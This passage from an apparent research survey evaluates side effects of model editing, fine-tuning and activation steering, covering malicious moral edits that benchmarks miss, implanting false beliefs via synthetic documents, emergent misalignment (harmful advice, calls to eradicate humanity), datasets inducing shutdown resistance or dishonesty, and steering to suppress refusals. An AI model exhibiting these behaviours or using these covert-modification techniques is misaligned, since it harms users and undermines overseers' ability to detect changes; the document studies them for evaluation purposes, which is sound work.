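Distance matters less as edits accumulate, because a model edited too many times fails everywhere. A single ROME edit barely lowers GPT-2 XL's Neighborhood Score, but after Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the score had fallen from 78.7% to 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between the old and new objects. On Llama 3, the same number of ROME edits lowered the score from 90.0% to 45.2%, and on zsRE the model gave the new answer to only 1.5% of the edited questions, so the later edits had wiped out the earlier ones. AlphaEdit's score on Llama 3 was much higher, at 77.2%, but still almost 13 points below the unedited model's. Wang and colleagues found that damage no longer decreased with distance after 200 ROME edits to closely connected facts. Perplexity had risen by 204 for the nearest facts on their similarity map and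 by 231 for facts with no connection to the edits. Unlearning may cause widespread damage after fewer changes. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy on the first of five edited facts slipped only from 55.0% to 53.5% as the other four edits followed, whereas after five rounds of unlearning, accuracy on the first fact had fallen from 54.2% to 27.2%. They interpret this as damage from the later rounds, which is hard to reconcile with their main finding that unlearning is gentler than editing.

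## Applying the tests to moral edits and behavioral fine-tuning

The tests described so far cover facts, and a tester can usually look up the right answer. Developers also want to change a model's moral judgments and behavior, and some researchers have applied the same tests to those changes. Moral judgments are the easiest to fit into these tests, since "Stealing is wrong" has much the same form as "The Louvre is in Paris".

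### Moral judgments in CounterFact's format

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) replaces the subject, relation and object used in knowledge editing with an action, a verb phrase and a judgment. One edit makes a model complete "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" with "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". GPT-4 wrote 300 such edits for each of four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Each edit comes with ten prompts that reword the action, ten that reword the verb phrase, and ten neighborhood prompts about other actions that should still get the original judgment.

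Ripa and Davies ran their experiments in 2024, mostly on GPT-2 XL, which was already old. They compared three editing methods with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and with LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Averages over all 1,200 edits were as follows:

| Method | Success on the edited prompt | Success on reworded actions | Success on reworded verbs | Change on neighborhood prompts |
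|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| In-context editing | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

ROME attaches the edit to the last token of the action phrase, and rewording the action removes that phrase from the prompt, which explains ROME's 0.27. Ripa and Davies also suggest that LoRA's lead could mean models spread moral reasoning more widely across their weights than they do facts. But ROME did well when only the verb changed, so the missing phrase probably accounts for most of the gap.

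Some rewordings are also harder than a factual paraphrase. In one of the paper's examples, the edit changes the judgment on cheating from "dishonesty" to "resourcefulness". The rewording replaces "cheating" with "committing academic dishonesty", so the new prompt contains the judgment that the edit was meant to remove.

### A locality score that hardly moves

Ripa and Davies first used the standard locality score on the neighborhood prompts, and it came out identical for every method. They took this to mean that the probabilities before and after each edit were perfectly equal, which can't be literally true, because their replacement score did detect small changes. The replacement is the average absolute change in probability:

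$$\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\bigl|\,p_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\,\bigr|$$

$N$ is the set of neighborhood prompts, and $y$ appears to be the original judgment. The measure compares the model before and after the edit, so it avoids the problems of reference answers. The method averages range from 0 to 0.0027, which is excellent if the test is sensitive enough, but scores this low could come from an insensitive test as easily as from a harmless edit.

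A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so the score can understate an edit's side effects. Suppose the model gives "accountability" a probability of 0.002 after some neighborhood prompt, and an edit reduces it to zero. The score for that prompt is 0.002, which looks like almost no change. Low starting values are likely here because a moral sentence has many good endings that share the probability. Owning up to an error could demonstrate honesty, integrity, courage or maturity, whereas "The Louvre stands in the city of" has only one right ending.

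Another result in the paper supports this reading. To check that the edits were new to the model, Ripa and Davies subtracted the new judgment's probability from the original judgment's before editing. The difference was close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics, with little variation, which most likely means that both judgments were improbable. It was slightly positive for deontology and largest for utilitarianism. The neighborhood scores follow the same order. For LoRA, they are 0.0000 for care and virtue ethics, 0.0011 for deontology and 0.0024 for utilitarianism, and the other methods with any change show the same pattern. The score apparently rose where the original judgment was probable enough for an edit to lower its probability.

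If $y$ is only the original judgment, the score also misses the failure that Ripa and Davies most wanted to detect, which is the new judgment appearing where it doesn't belong. "Self-incrimination" could become a common ending for all sorts of actions while the probability of "accountability", already low, fell only slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would register that change. The identical results on the standard score would be reassuring if the top answers had never changed, which is hard to believe of in-context editing because it puts new text in front of every prompt.

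Ripa and Davies write that these scores seem promising at first glance but that their prompts and evaluation method for locality are limited. They describe this part of the study as preliminary.

Even with a more sensitive score, it would be unclear how far a moral edit should spread. One edit changes stealing from a store from "criminal activity" to "social rebellion", and the neighborhood prompts cover embezzlement, smuggling and illegal downloading, which should all remain "criminal activity". Changing the Louvre's location in a model gives no reason to change the Eiffel Tower's. But people expect similar acts to be judged alike, so a model that classifies shoplifting as social rebellion has some reason to classify illegal downloading the same way. Whether that counts as spillover or as an entailed change depends on why the model reclassified shoplifting, and the edit doesn't supply a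 reason.

Moral judgments also don't always exclude one another. One edit replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects, but it can protect both. If the edited model gives both answers, the edit has worked and the answers don't contradict each other.

### Editing what an agent does

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edit a model's behavior as well as its moral judgments. In a behavior edit, the triplet's subject is a scenario and its object is what the model does in it. For example, a student discussing a group project can either credit teammates or exaggerate their own part. In a judgment edit, the subject is an action and the object is a moral verdict on it.

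Huang and colleagues count only questions that express the edited scenarios as in scope. A model edited to exaggerate its part in a group project should therefore be as honest as before in a job interview. They made single edits and measured moral accuracy on other scenarios, using a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios drawn from ten datasets. They report that one edit could broadly raise or lower moral accuracy, and that ROME and fine-tuning shifted it more than in-context editing did.

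By their own definition, this is a large failure of locality, yet they present it as a capability of the method. Someone who wants a generally kinder agent would welcome the spread, so a tester needs to know the goal before scoring the result. The finding contrasts sharply with CounterMoral's near-zero scores for ROME. The models and questions differ, but an insensitive test would produce the same contrast.

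The cause of the shift is less certain. Huang and colleagues compare each edited model with the unedited one but not with a model that received a morally neutral edit, so some of the shift could come from editing itself. On questions with two possible answers, an edited model might also repeat the answer it had learned. If "A" is correct half the time, a model that always answers "A" scores 50%, whatever its moral tendencies. A clear improvement after a benevolent edit would be harder to explain this way than a decline after a malicious one.

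In a separate test for side effects, they ran the edited Llama3-8B on two sets of general-knowledge questions, a set of mathematics problems and a test of logical inference between sentences. No average moved by more than 1.2 points. They conclude that a malicious edit would be hard to notice, which follows from the results, and that the edits have few side effects, which conflicts with their own finding about moral accuracy. None of the four includes moral questions, so the tests missed the shift for much the same reason that MMLU misses damage to facts near an edit. The mathematics test may not detect much of anything, because the unedited model scored 99.6% on it when told to give only a number, which is suspiciously high for a model of that size and age.

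### Control queries for edits made by an AI agent

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edit a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The agent's task was to raise the model's BLEU score on second-order differential equations by changing at most 131,072 weights. BLEU measures how closely the written answer matches the notation of a reference answer.

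Koltcov and colleagues note that judging an edit requires control queries, which test whether the rest of the model is intact. They used two other kinds of equation as controls and required that the score on these not fall. In three runs, the target score rose from 0.461 to between 0.551 and 0.590. The score on one control type, equations with a polynomial right-hand side, rose from 0.363 to between 0.589 and 0.886.

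The edits passed because the rule prohibited only declines. A before-and-after measure would have flagged the change on the polynomial equations. The agent had taught the model to write formulas in the references' style, for instance with braces around subscripts, and that habit applies to any equation. The control queries therefore showed that the edit had mainly taught a way of writing formulas, though this could not be seen from the pass mark.

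As a second control, Koltcov and colleagues checked each solution by substituting it back into the equation, and never showed the agent the results. On new problems, the edited models solved 76% to 83% of the second-order equations, compared with 81% for the original, so the higher BLEU score reflected notation rather than better mathematics. When the researchers made one of the edits 1.5 times as strong, BLEU was 0.542, still above its original value, but the share of correct solutions on the development problems fell from 88% to 40%.

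They also tried random edits of the same size in the same layers, which changed the target score by no more than about 0.007. This control separates the effects of a particular edit from those of disturbing the weights at all. It would work equally well for side effects, but the moral-editing studies don't include it. The main gap in their tests is that every control query was a differential equation, so the results don't show whether the edits affected anything else the model can do.

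### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also install a fact, and it seems to implant it more deeply than weight editing does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the target model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents, written by another model, that treat the false fact as true.

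They start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact holds, which supplies background that a bare triplet lacks. If the fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

Their tests of depth go well beyond paraphrases:

- **Generality.** The model has to use the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
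- **Robustness.** Slocum and colleagues tell the model that its training included something false and ask it to reason from first principles. They also ask it to find the error in a text that assumes the fact, and have a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, then check how it classifies the implanted fact.

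Prompting and fine-tuning did well on generality, while AlphaEdit did badly. Under pressure, the prompted model often gave up the false belief, but the fine-tuned model usually kept it unless the fact was absurd. Ordinary probes classified most facts implanted by prompting or fine-tuning as true. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them, but it missed every fact about events after the model's training cutoff and three of five plausible falsehoods about earlier events.

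The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which links a short subject to a short object, so Slocum and colleagues had to cut each description into single-sentence edits, many of them still awkwardly long. But adding more edits per claim didn't help, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation.

The questions about ovens and bakeries test for entailed changes. Slocum and colleagues also tested for a form of spillover they call salience, meaning how often the model brings up the implanted subject when nobody asked about it. One false fact concerned the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. They asked questions about closely and distantly related topics, and unrelated questions that contained likely trigger words. A fine-tuned model might mention Relyvrio as an example when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. They counted every mention,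 whether or not what the model said about the drug was true.

Fine-tuning on the documents alone made such mentions much more common than in the original model. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced them. They fell further when every synthetic document also began with the same marker, which the model was not trained to produce, so that it learned to bring up the subject mainly after seeing the marker. Even then, the model mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original did.

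A CounterFact-style neighborhood prompt would miss this, because the career advice can be sound and contain no wrong word. The problem resembles the "loud facts" that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found after ROME edits, except that here the prompt doesn't need to mention the subject. Slocum and colleagues don't report salience for AlphaEdit, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning's greater depth comes with more spillover than weight editing causes. Neither the depth tests nor the salience tests check whether neighboring facts, such as the right temperature for bread, stayed the same.

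### Would neighborhood prompts have caught emergent misalignment?

In the cases so far, the tester knew roughly where to look for side effects, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a case where nobody did. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

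A tester who followed CounterFact's recipe would keep the relation and vary the subject. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, that means making other programming requests, such as a login page in another language or a review of someone else's script. These prompts could show whether the model now writes insecure code across programming tasks. They would not include a question about making quick cash, so the tester would miss the more important change, in how the model answers questions unrelated to code.

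A second case comes from *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025). As *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, a model trained on outdated names for birds answers as if it were living in the 19th century. The obvious neighbors to test are the names of other animals and plants. Testing them might have revealed a change, because a model with a 19th-century outlook could well use old names for mammals too. But the tester would probably have concluded that the training had spread to other names, which sounds minor, and would have had no reason to ask the model what year it is.

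Choosing prompts is even harder when the training data is harmless, because a tester checking for side effects of a taste in music, for example, is unlikely to look for harmful advice. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, describes fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. The models then answered each of eight standard open-ended questions 150 times. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after the aesthetic data and 4.52% after the scatological data, close to the 4.01% that other researchers had found with insecure code.

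Misbehavior at rates this low is easy to miss even when the prompts are right. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers and a tester collects one answer to each of ten prompts, the chance of seeing no misbehavior at all is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A test of free-form behavior therefore has to sample many answers, whereas ten prompts can be enough for CounterFact because it measures the model's probabilities directly.

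Neighborhood prompts can detect some behavioral changes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples can make a model behave worse, but mainly in the domain of the training data. For instance, training on privacy examples mostly affected answers about privacy. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate of misaligned answers on privacy rose to 13% after training on safety. Broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase in misalignment. Questions close to the training data would have caught this problem, which the wide-ranging questions that reveal emergent misalignment would have missed.

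### Nearness inside the model

"Near" has meant near in topic up to this point. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is much less surprising if distance is measured inside the model. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations $h(x)$ on each test prompt $x$ and the average activation $\bar h_D$ over the prompts in the training data. The distance is

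$$d(x)=1-\cos\bigl(h(x),\bar h_D\bigr)$$

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were to 822 real user prompts, chosen because each could be answered harmfully. Answers were rated more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The result resembles a ripple curve, with distance measured using the model itself instead of between Wikipedia articles.

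Choosing neighborhood prompts by this distance would therefore have included many of the inputs where the change appeared, even if their topics looked unrelated. The correlation may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues plot averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and if they computed the correlation from those averages, it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. They also report the layer with the best result, though many other layers show the same pattern.

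Another possible explanation is that open-ended prompts leave more room for evil answers. In the three datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts were closer to the training data, so the effects of distance and openness are hard to separate. For insecure code, openness and distance were not strongly related, and distance still predicted the damage.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result. Misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well the model would score on individual questions afterwards.

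The form of the data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either requests for advice or code to complete, the code versions produced less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more evenly across subject areas than across tasks. A model trained on bad tutoring in one subject also tutored badly in others, more so than a model trained on bad critiques did.

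This makes CounterFact's recipe more likely to detect the problem than the insecure-code case suggests. Keeping the relation and changing the subject corresponds to keeping the task and changing the subject area, where the effect is usually strongest. Someone testing a bad tutor would ask for tutoring in history as well as mathematics and would probably find the problem, but might still underestimate how far it had spread to other tasks.

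Which prompts to try also depends on why the change spreads. Many researchers think that narrow training strengthens a persona, a general character that the model can adopt. If so, a tester should ask questions that would expose that character, even if they are far from the training data. For example, "What year is it?" is a good question for a model that has taken on a 19th-century persona. Li and colleagues reject this account for emergent misalignment, because models prompted to act evil showed no such decline with distance. They did not test the bird names, so the persona explanation, which seems more natural there, could still be right for that case.

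### Testing outside the training domain

EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built, works the other way around from CounterFact. It removes the prompts closest to the training data and tests on the rest. For a behavior $b$ with test prompts $E_b$ and a training dataset $D$, it keeps

$$E_{b,D}=\{x\in E_b \mid \text{dom}(x)\neq\text{dom}(D)\}$$

where $\text{dom}$ is one of 15 subject areas. A request for malware, for example, doesn't count when the training data was insecure code, because a harmful answer there might just be the trained behavior. The benchmark has 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hatred of humans. It compares each model with itself before fine-tuning and separately tracks refusals, coherence and general ability, so that a model that has merely become confused doesn't count as malicious.

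For 12 of its 13 training datasets, EMERGE also includes a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. These controls showed almost no increase in misbehavior, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the increases in the models trained on bad answers. Huang and colleagues had no such comparison for their moral edits.

Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. A single rate doesn't show these differences, just as a combined score didn't distinguish updating the right facts from damaging the wrong ones.

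EMERGE has gaps too. It leaves out the training domain, so it would miss most of the damage in the privacy example, where the change stayed close to that domain. It also tests only for the misbehavior on its list. A model that answers as if it were the 19th century might be counted under hallucination, but the score would not identify what had changed.

Any such list depends on someone guessing what could go wrong, and people often guess wrong. Ye and colleagues used automated search to produce 6,575 small training datasets that look ordinary but each cause one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They then tested whether machine learning researchers could predict what 64 of the datasets would do. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier model in 86%, where chance was 50%.

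The search favored datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, so people may do better with typical training data. But such effects also occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased the model's dishonesty after deployment. The frontier model's 86% suggests that a tester could ask a strong model to read the training data and propose behaviors to check. In this experiment, though, the model only had to recognize the right behavior, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

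## Applying the tests to steering

An edited or fine-tuned model has one fixed set of weights, so a tester can compare it with the original once and for all. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it runs, and the person using it can turn the change up or down. To make a steering vector for concision, for example, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that call for short and long answers, records the model's activations on both at one layer, and takes the average difference. Adding the vector during generation gives

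$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, $\bar n$ is the typical size of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the behavior.

### Locality without unrelated inputs

When ROME edits a model to place the Louvre in Rome, other subjects change only to the extent that their keys overlap with the Louvre's. Steering, however, usually adds the same vector to a layer's activations for a question about Japan's capital as for a request for a summary, so no input is unrelated to the intervention. Testers can still specify which behaviors should stay the same. For example, steering a model toward concision should not make it less honest, and its answer about Japan may get shorter but should still be "Tokyo". Most steering tests therefore use the same set of prompts throughout and vary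 the behavior they measure, whereas CounterFact keeps the relation fixed and varies the subject.

Some steering methods again separate the inputs an edit should affect from those it should not. *SAKE* (2025) edits facts by steering, and first checks whether a stored edit is relevant to the input, much as SERAC does. Ordinary neighborhood prompts can test such methods, but a method can still score well on them by doing nothing. In one setting in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), which also edits facts by steering, GPT-2 XL scored 0.998 for specificity on CounterFact but only 0.008 for accuracy on the edited facts.

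Any steering vector has perfect locality when its strength $\alpha$ is zero, because the model is unchanged. A locality score for steering therefore means little without the strength used and the size of the intended effect at that strength.

### Side effects and the dose

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie, at a wide range of strengths. As strength increased, the trait became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then faded, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. For most behaviors, steering past the peak therefore makes all three worse. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received the persona in the prompt. The steering average seems to include strengths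 well past the peak, so it probably overstates how much relevance is lost at a well-chosen strength.

A sensible dose needs a definition, and Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, supplies one. Raj sets a budget for lost accuracy and looks for the strength that changes the behavior most without exceeding it on any of three benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The chosen strength then faces new questions, with no further adjustment. Raj did this for seven behaviors in four models, steering each behavior up and down, which makes 56 cases:

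| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength above zero | Of these, cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest budget, the intended effect held up in 23 of the 24 cases, and most failures were on the benchmarks. Some of these failures may be false alarms. A case passes only if the worse end of the confidence interval stays within budget, so with a budget of one point, a harmless vector can fail by chance.

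The budget also protects performance only on the measures it includes. At the three-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is better evidence than any single result. Larger interventions tended to raise perplexity more, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

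Side effects also depend on the inputs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing behavior, including prompting and fine-tuning, and repeated part of the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, a vector made from average differences raised the target concept by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. Relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.27 points in English but by 0.61 in the other languages. A tester who checked only that the steering still worked in Korean would have missed the larger loss of relevance. Writing the target into the prompt raised the concept by 0.96 points in English and lowered relevance by 0.11.

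### A matrix of cross-effects

A benchmark like MMLU can show that steering made a model less capable, but not that steering it toward thoroughness also made it more cautious. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviors of AI assistants and measured how steering each one changed all the others. The behaviors included empathy, strictness in refusing requests, use of analogies, and adding security checks to code.

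They used three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A behavior can't change on prompts where it has no reason to appear, so they wrote 96 prompts, 16 in each of six categories: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing, and borderline-harmful requests.

For every steering vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. They then generated four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths in that range, about 128,000 answers per steered model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always from 1 to 4.

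Ong and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt. If $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of the score for behavior $j$ on prompt $p$ as the strength of vector $i$ increases, the cross-effect is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\hat\beta_{ijp},\qquad \Delta_{ij}=w_iM_{ij}$$

$P$ is the number of prompts and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths. If the range runs from −0.04 to 0.04 and the average slope is 5, the total change $\Delta_{ij}$ is $0.08\times5=0.4$ points. The lines fit fairly well, with only slight curvature. This is compatible with the peak that Bas and Novak found, because Ong and colleagues only used strengths at which the text stayed coherent.

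The matrix includes only vectors that reliably changed their target behavior, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. It includes all 67 behaviors as possible side effects.

### What the matrix shows

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant cross-effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative, the habit of volunteering suggestions, by 1.09 points. On the same model, steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected 9.

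These figures measure the change from the most negative steering strength to the most positive. Going from the unsteered model to a vector's maximum strength would produce roughly half that change, so the typical side effect in practice is closer to a tenth of a point.

Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control covered only six combinations and one random seed, but the gap between random and steering vectors is so large that the disturbance from adding any vector is unlikely to explain most of the matrix. The results were also consistent when the prompts were split into two separate halves, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between the resulting matrices.

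A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three matrices. It ranges from terse answers to ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. Much of the apparent long list of side effects therefore reflects one change in how much the model elaborates. Two checks are evidence against the possibility that the judge created this pattern by scoring long answers higher on everything. On unsteered answers, the leading pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance in the judge's scores, and differences in length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the cross-effects. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

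The matrix doesn't separate spillover from changes that the steered behavior entails. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points. The study defines a minimal answer as one containing only what the user asked for and initiative as offering more, so this drop is hardly a side effect. Ong and colleagues checked whether such cases inflate the count of significant effects. Pairs of behaviors that almost never appear together in ordinary answers made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so outright opposites don't drive the result. The check wouldn't catch looser overlaps, such as seeking clarification and being sensitive to ambiguity, where a change in one naturally brings some change in the other.

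The judge's agreement with human ratings is another weak point. On a sample of answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of a second language model. One author also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors, correcting a language model's draft ratings without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement between these ratings and the judge's met the study's own threshold for only four behaviors. The matrix is therefore good evidence of what a language model notices in steered answers, but weaker evidence of what a user would notice.

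### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of whether each will strengthen the other's behavior, though researchers often use it to check a new vector, for instance by comparing it with the vector for refusal. In the three matrices, raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in held-out cross-effects. The best of several refinements explained 23%, and which one was best depended on the model. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the effect on refusal, so a low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe.

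Raj found much the same with other vectors and other models. Across 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between two vectors' cosine similarity and the effect of steering with one on the behavior associated with the other was 0.29. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04, so similarity weakly predicted the direction of a side effect and barely predicted its size.

Cosine similarity predicts cross-effects badly partly because they can run in opposite directions. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both effects correctly when their signs differ. But this can't be the main reason for its poor predictions, because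 the signs agreed in about three quarters or more of the pairs with significant effects both ways.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues then predicted cross-effects without steering the model. Like GradSim, which compares facts by their gradients, their method needs only the unchanged model. It uses one to two thousand ordinary answers, the judge's scores for them, and the model's activations at two layers, the one where steering would happen and a second four or five layers later.

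From these answers they fit two things. The first is a probe $r_j$ for each behavior, a set of weights that estimates the judge's score from the activation at the later layer. The second is a matrix $W$ that estimates the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast for the effect of vector $v_i$ on behavior $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle Wv_i,\,r_j\rangle$$

$W$ carries the push forward to the later layer, and the inner product measures how far it would move the probe's estimate.

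The forecast can differ in the two directions because it represents the steered behavior by a vector and the affected behavior by a probe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that activations have only two dimensions and $W$ changes nothing:

| Behavior | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.6) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.5) |

Steering toward thoroughness moves the estimate for disclosing uncertainty by $1\cdot0.3+0\cdot0.5=0.3$. Steering toward disclosing uncertainty moves the estimate for thoroughness by $0.6\cdot0.4+0.8\cdot(-0.6)=-0.24$. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is 0.6 in both directions.

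Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviors whose measured cross-effects they had held back, and only for affected behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably. The table shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a new vector, then how often it got the direction right for the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
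| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Rank correlation, raw cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Rank correlation, copying the most similar vector already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Highest correlation that measurement noise allows | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Direction correct, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Direction correct, raw cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |

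Always guessing the more common direction would be right 50% to 58% of the time, so the forecasts are informative. They also rank side effects better than cosine similarity does. But the paper presents predicting direction as the method's main strength, and its lead over cosine similarity on that task is only two to four points. In an appendix, Ong and colleagues compared the two on matching cases and couldn't distinguish the difference from zero on any of the models. The clearer advantage is that the method can cover behaviors that have a probe but no working steering vector.

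The size of a side effect is harder to forecast than its direction. Some behaviors change no matter what the researcher steers, so a list of the ones that changed most in earlier experiments identifies the largest side effects better than the forecast does. Both that list and copying from a similar vector require a matrix that someone has already measured. The paper's phrase "remarkably forecastable" is too generous for correlations below 0.4 when the ceiling is above 0.8. The forecasts can suggest which behaviors to test first, but they are far too weak to replace the tests.

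### Side effects on safety

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas related to safety, whereas the list of 67 behaviors mostly describes an assistant's manner. Siu, Crispino and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to suppress refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias. They included suppressing refusals, as an attacker would, to see how easily a model's safeguards fail.

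Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that a vector achieves. If it raises a score from 80% to 90%, it closes half the gap to a perfect score and gets 0.5. Side effects, which they call entanglement, are the typical size of the changes on every dataset outside the target area:

$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\bigl(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\bigr)^2}$$

$D$ is the set of those datasets, and $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Suppose one score rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and a third stays the same. The average change is zero, but entanglement is $\sqrt{200/3}\approx8.2$ points. Gains and losses on different datasets therefore don't cancel, as they do in drawdown, but they can still cancel within a dataset. Like other before-and-after measures, entanglement counts improvements as side effects. That suits political opinions,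 where neither direction is an improvement, better than sycophancy.

Social behaviors, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, worsened most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%, but the loss was severe on Llama and negligible on Qwen. Reducing hallucinations shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Gemma moved left and Llama moved right, so a tester couldn't have predicted one model's shift from the other's.

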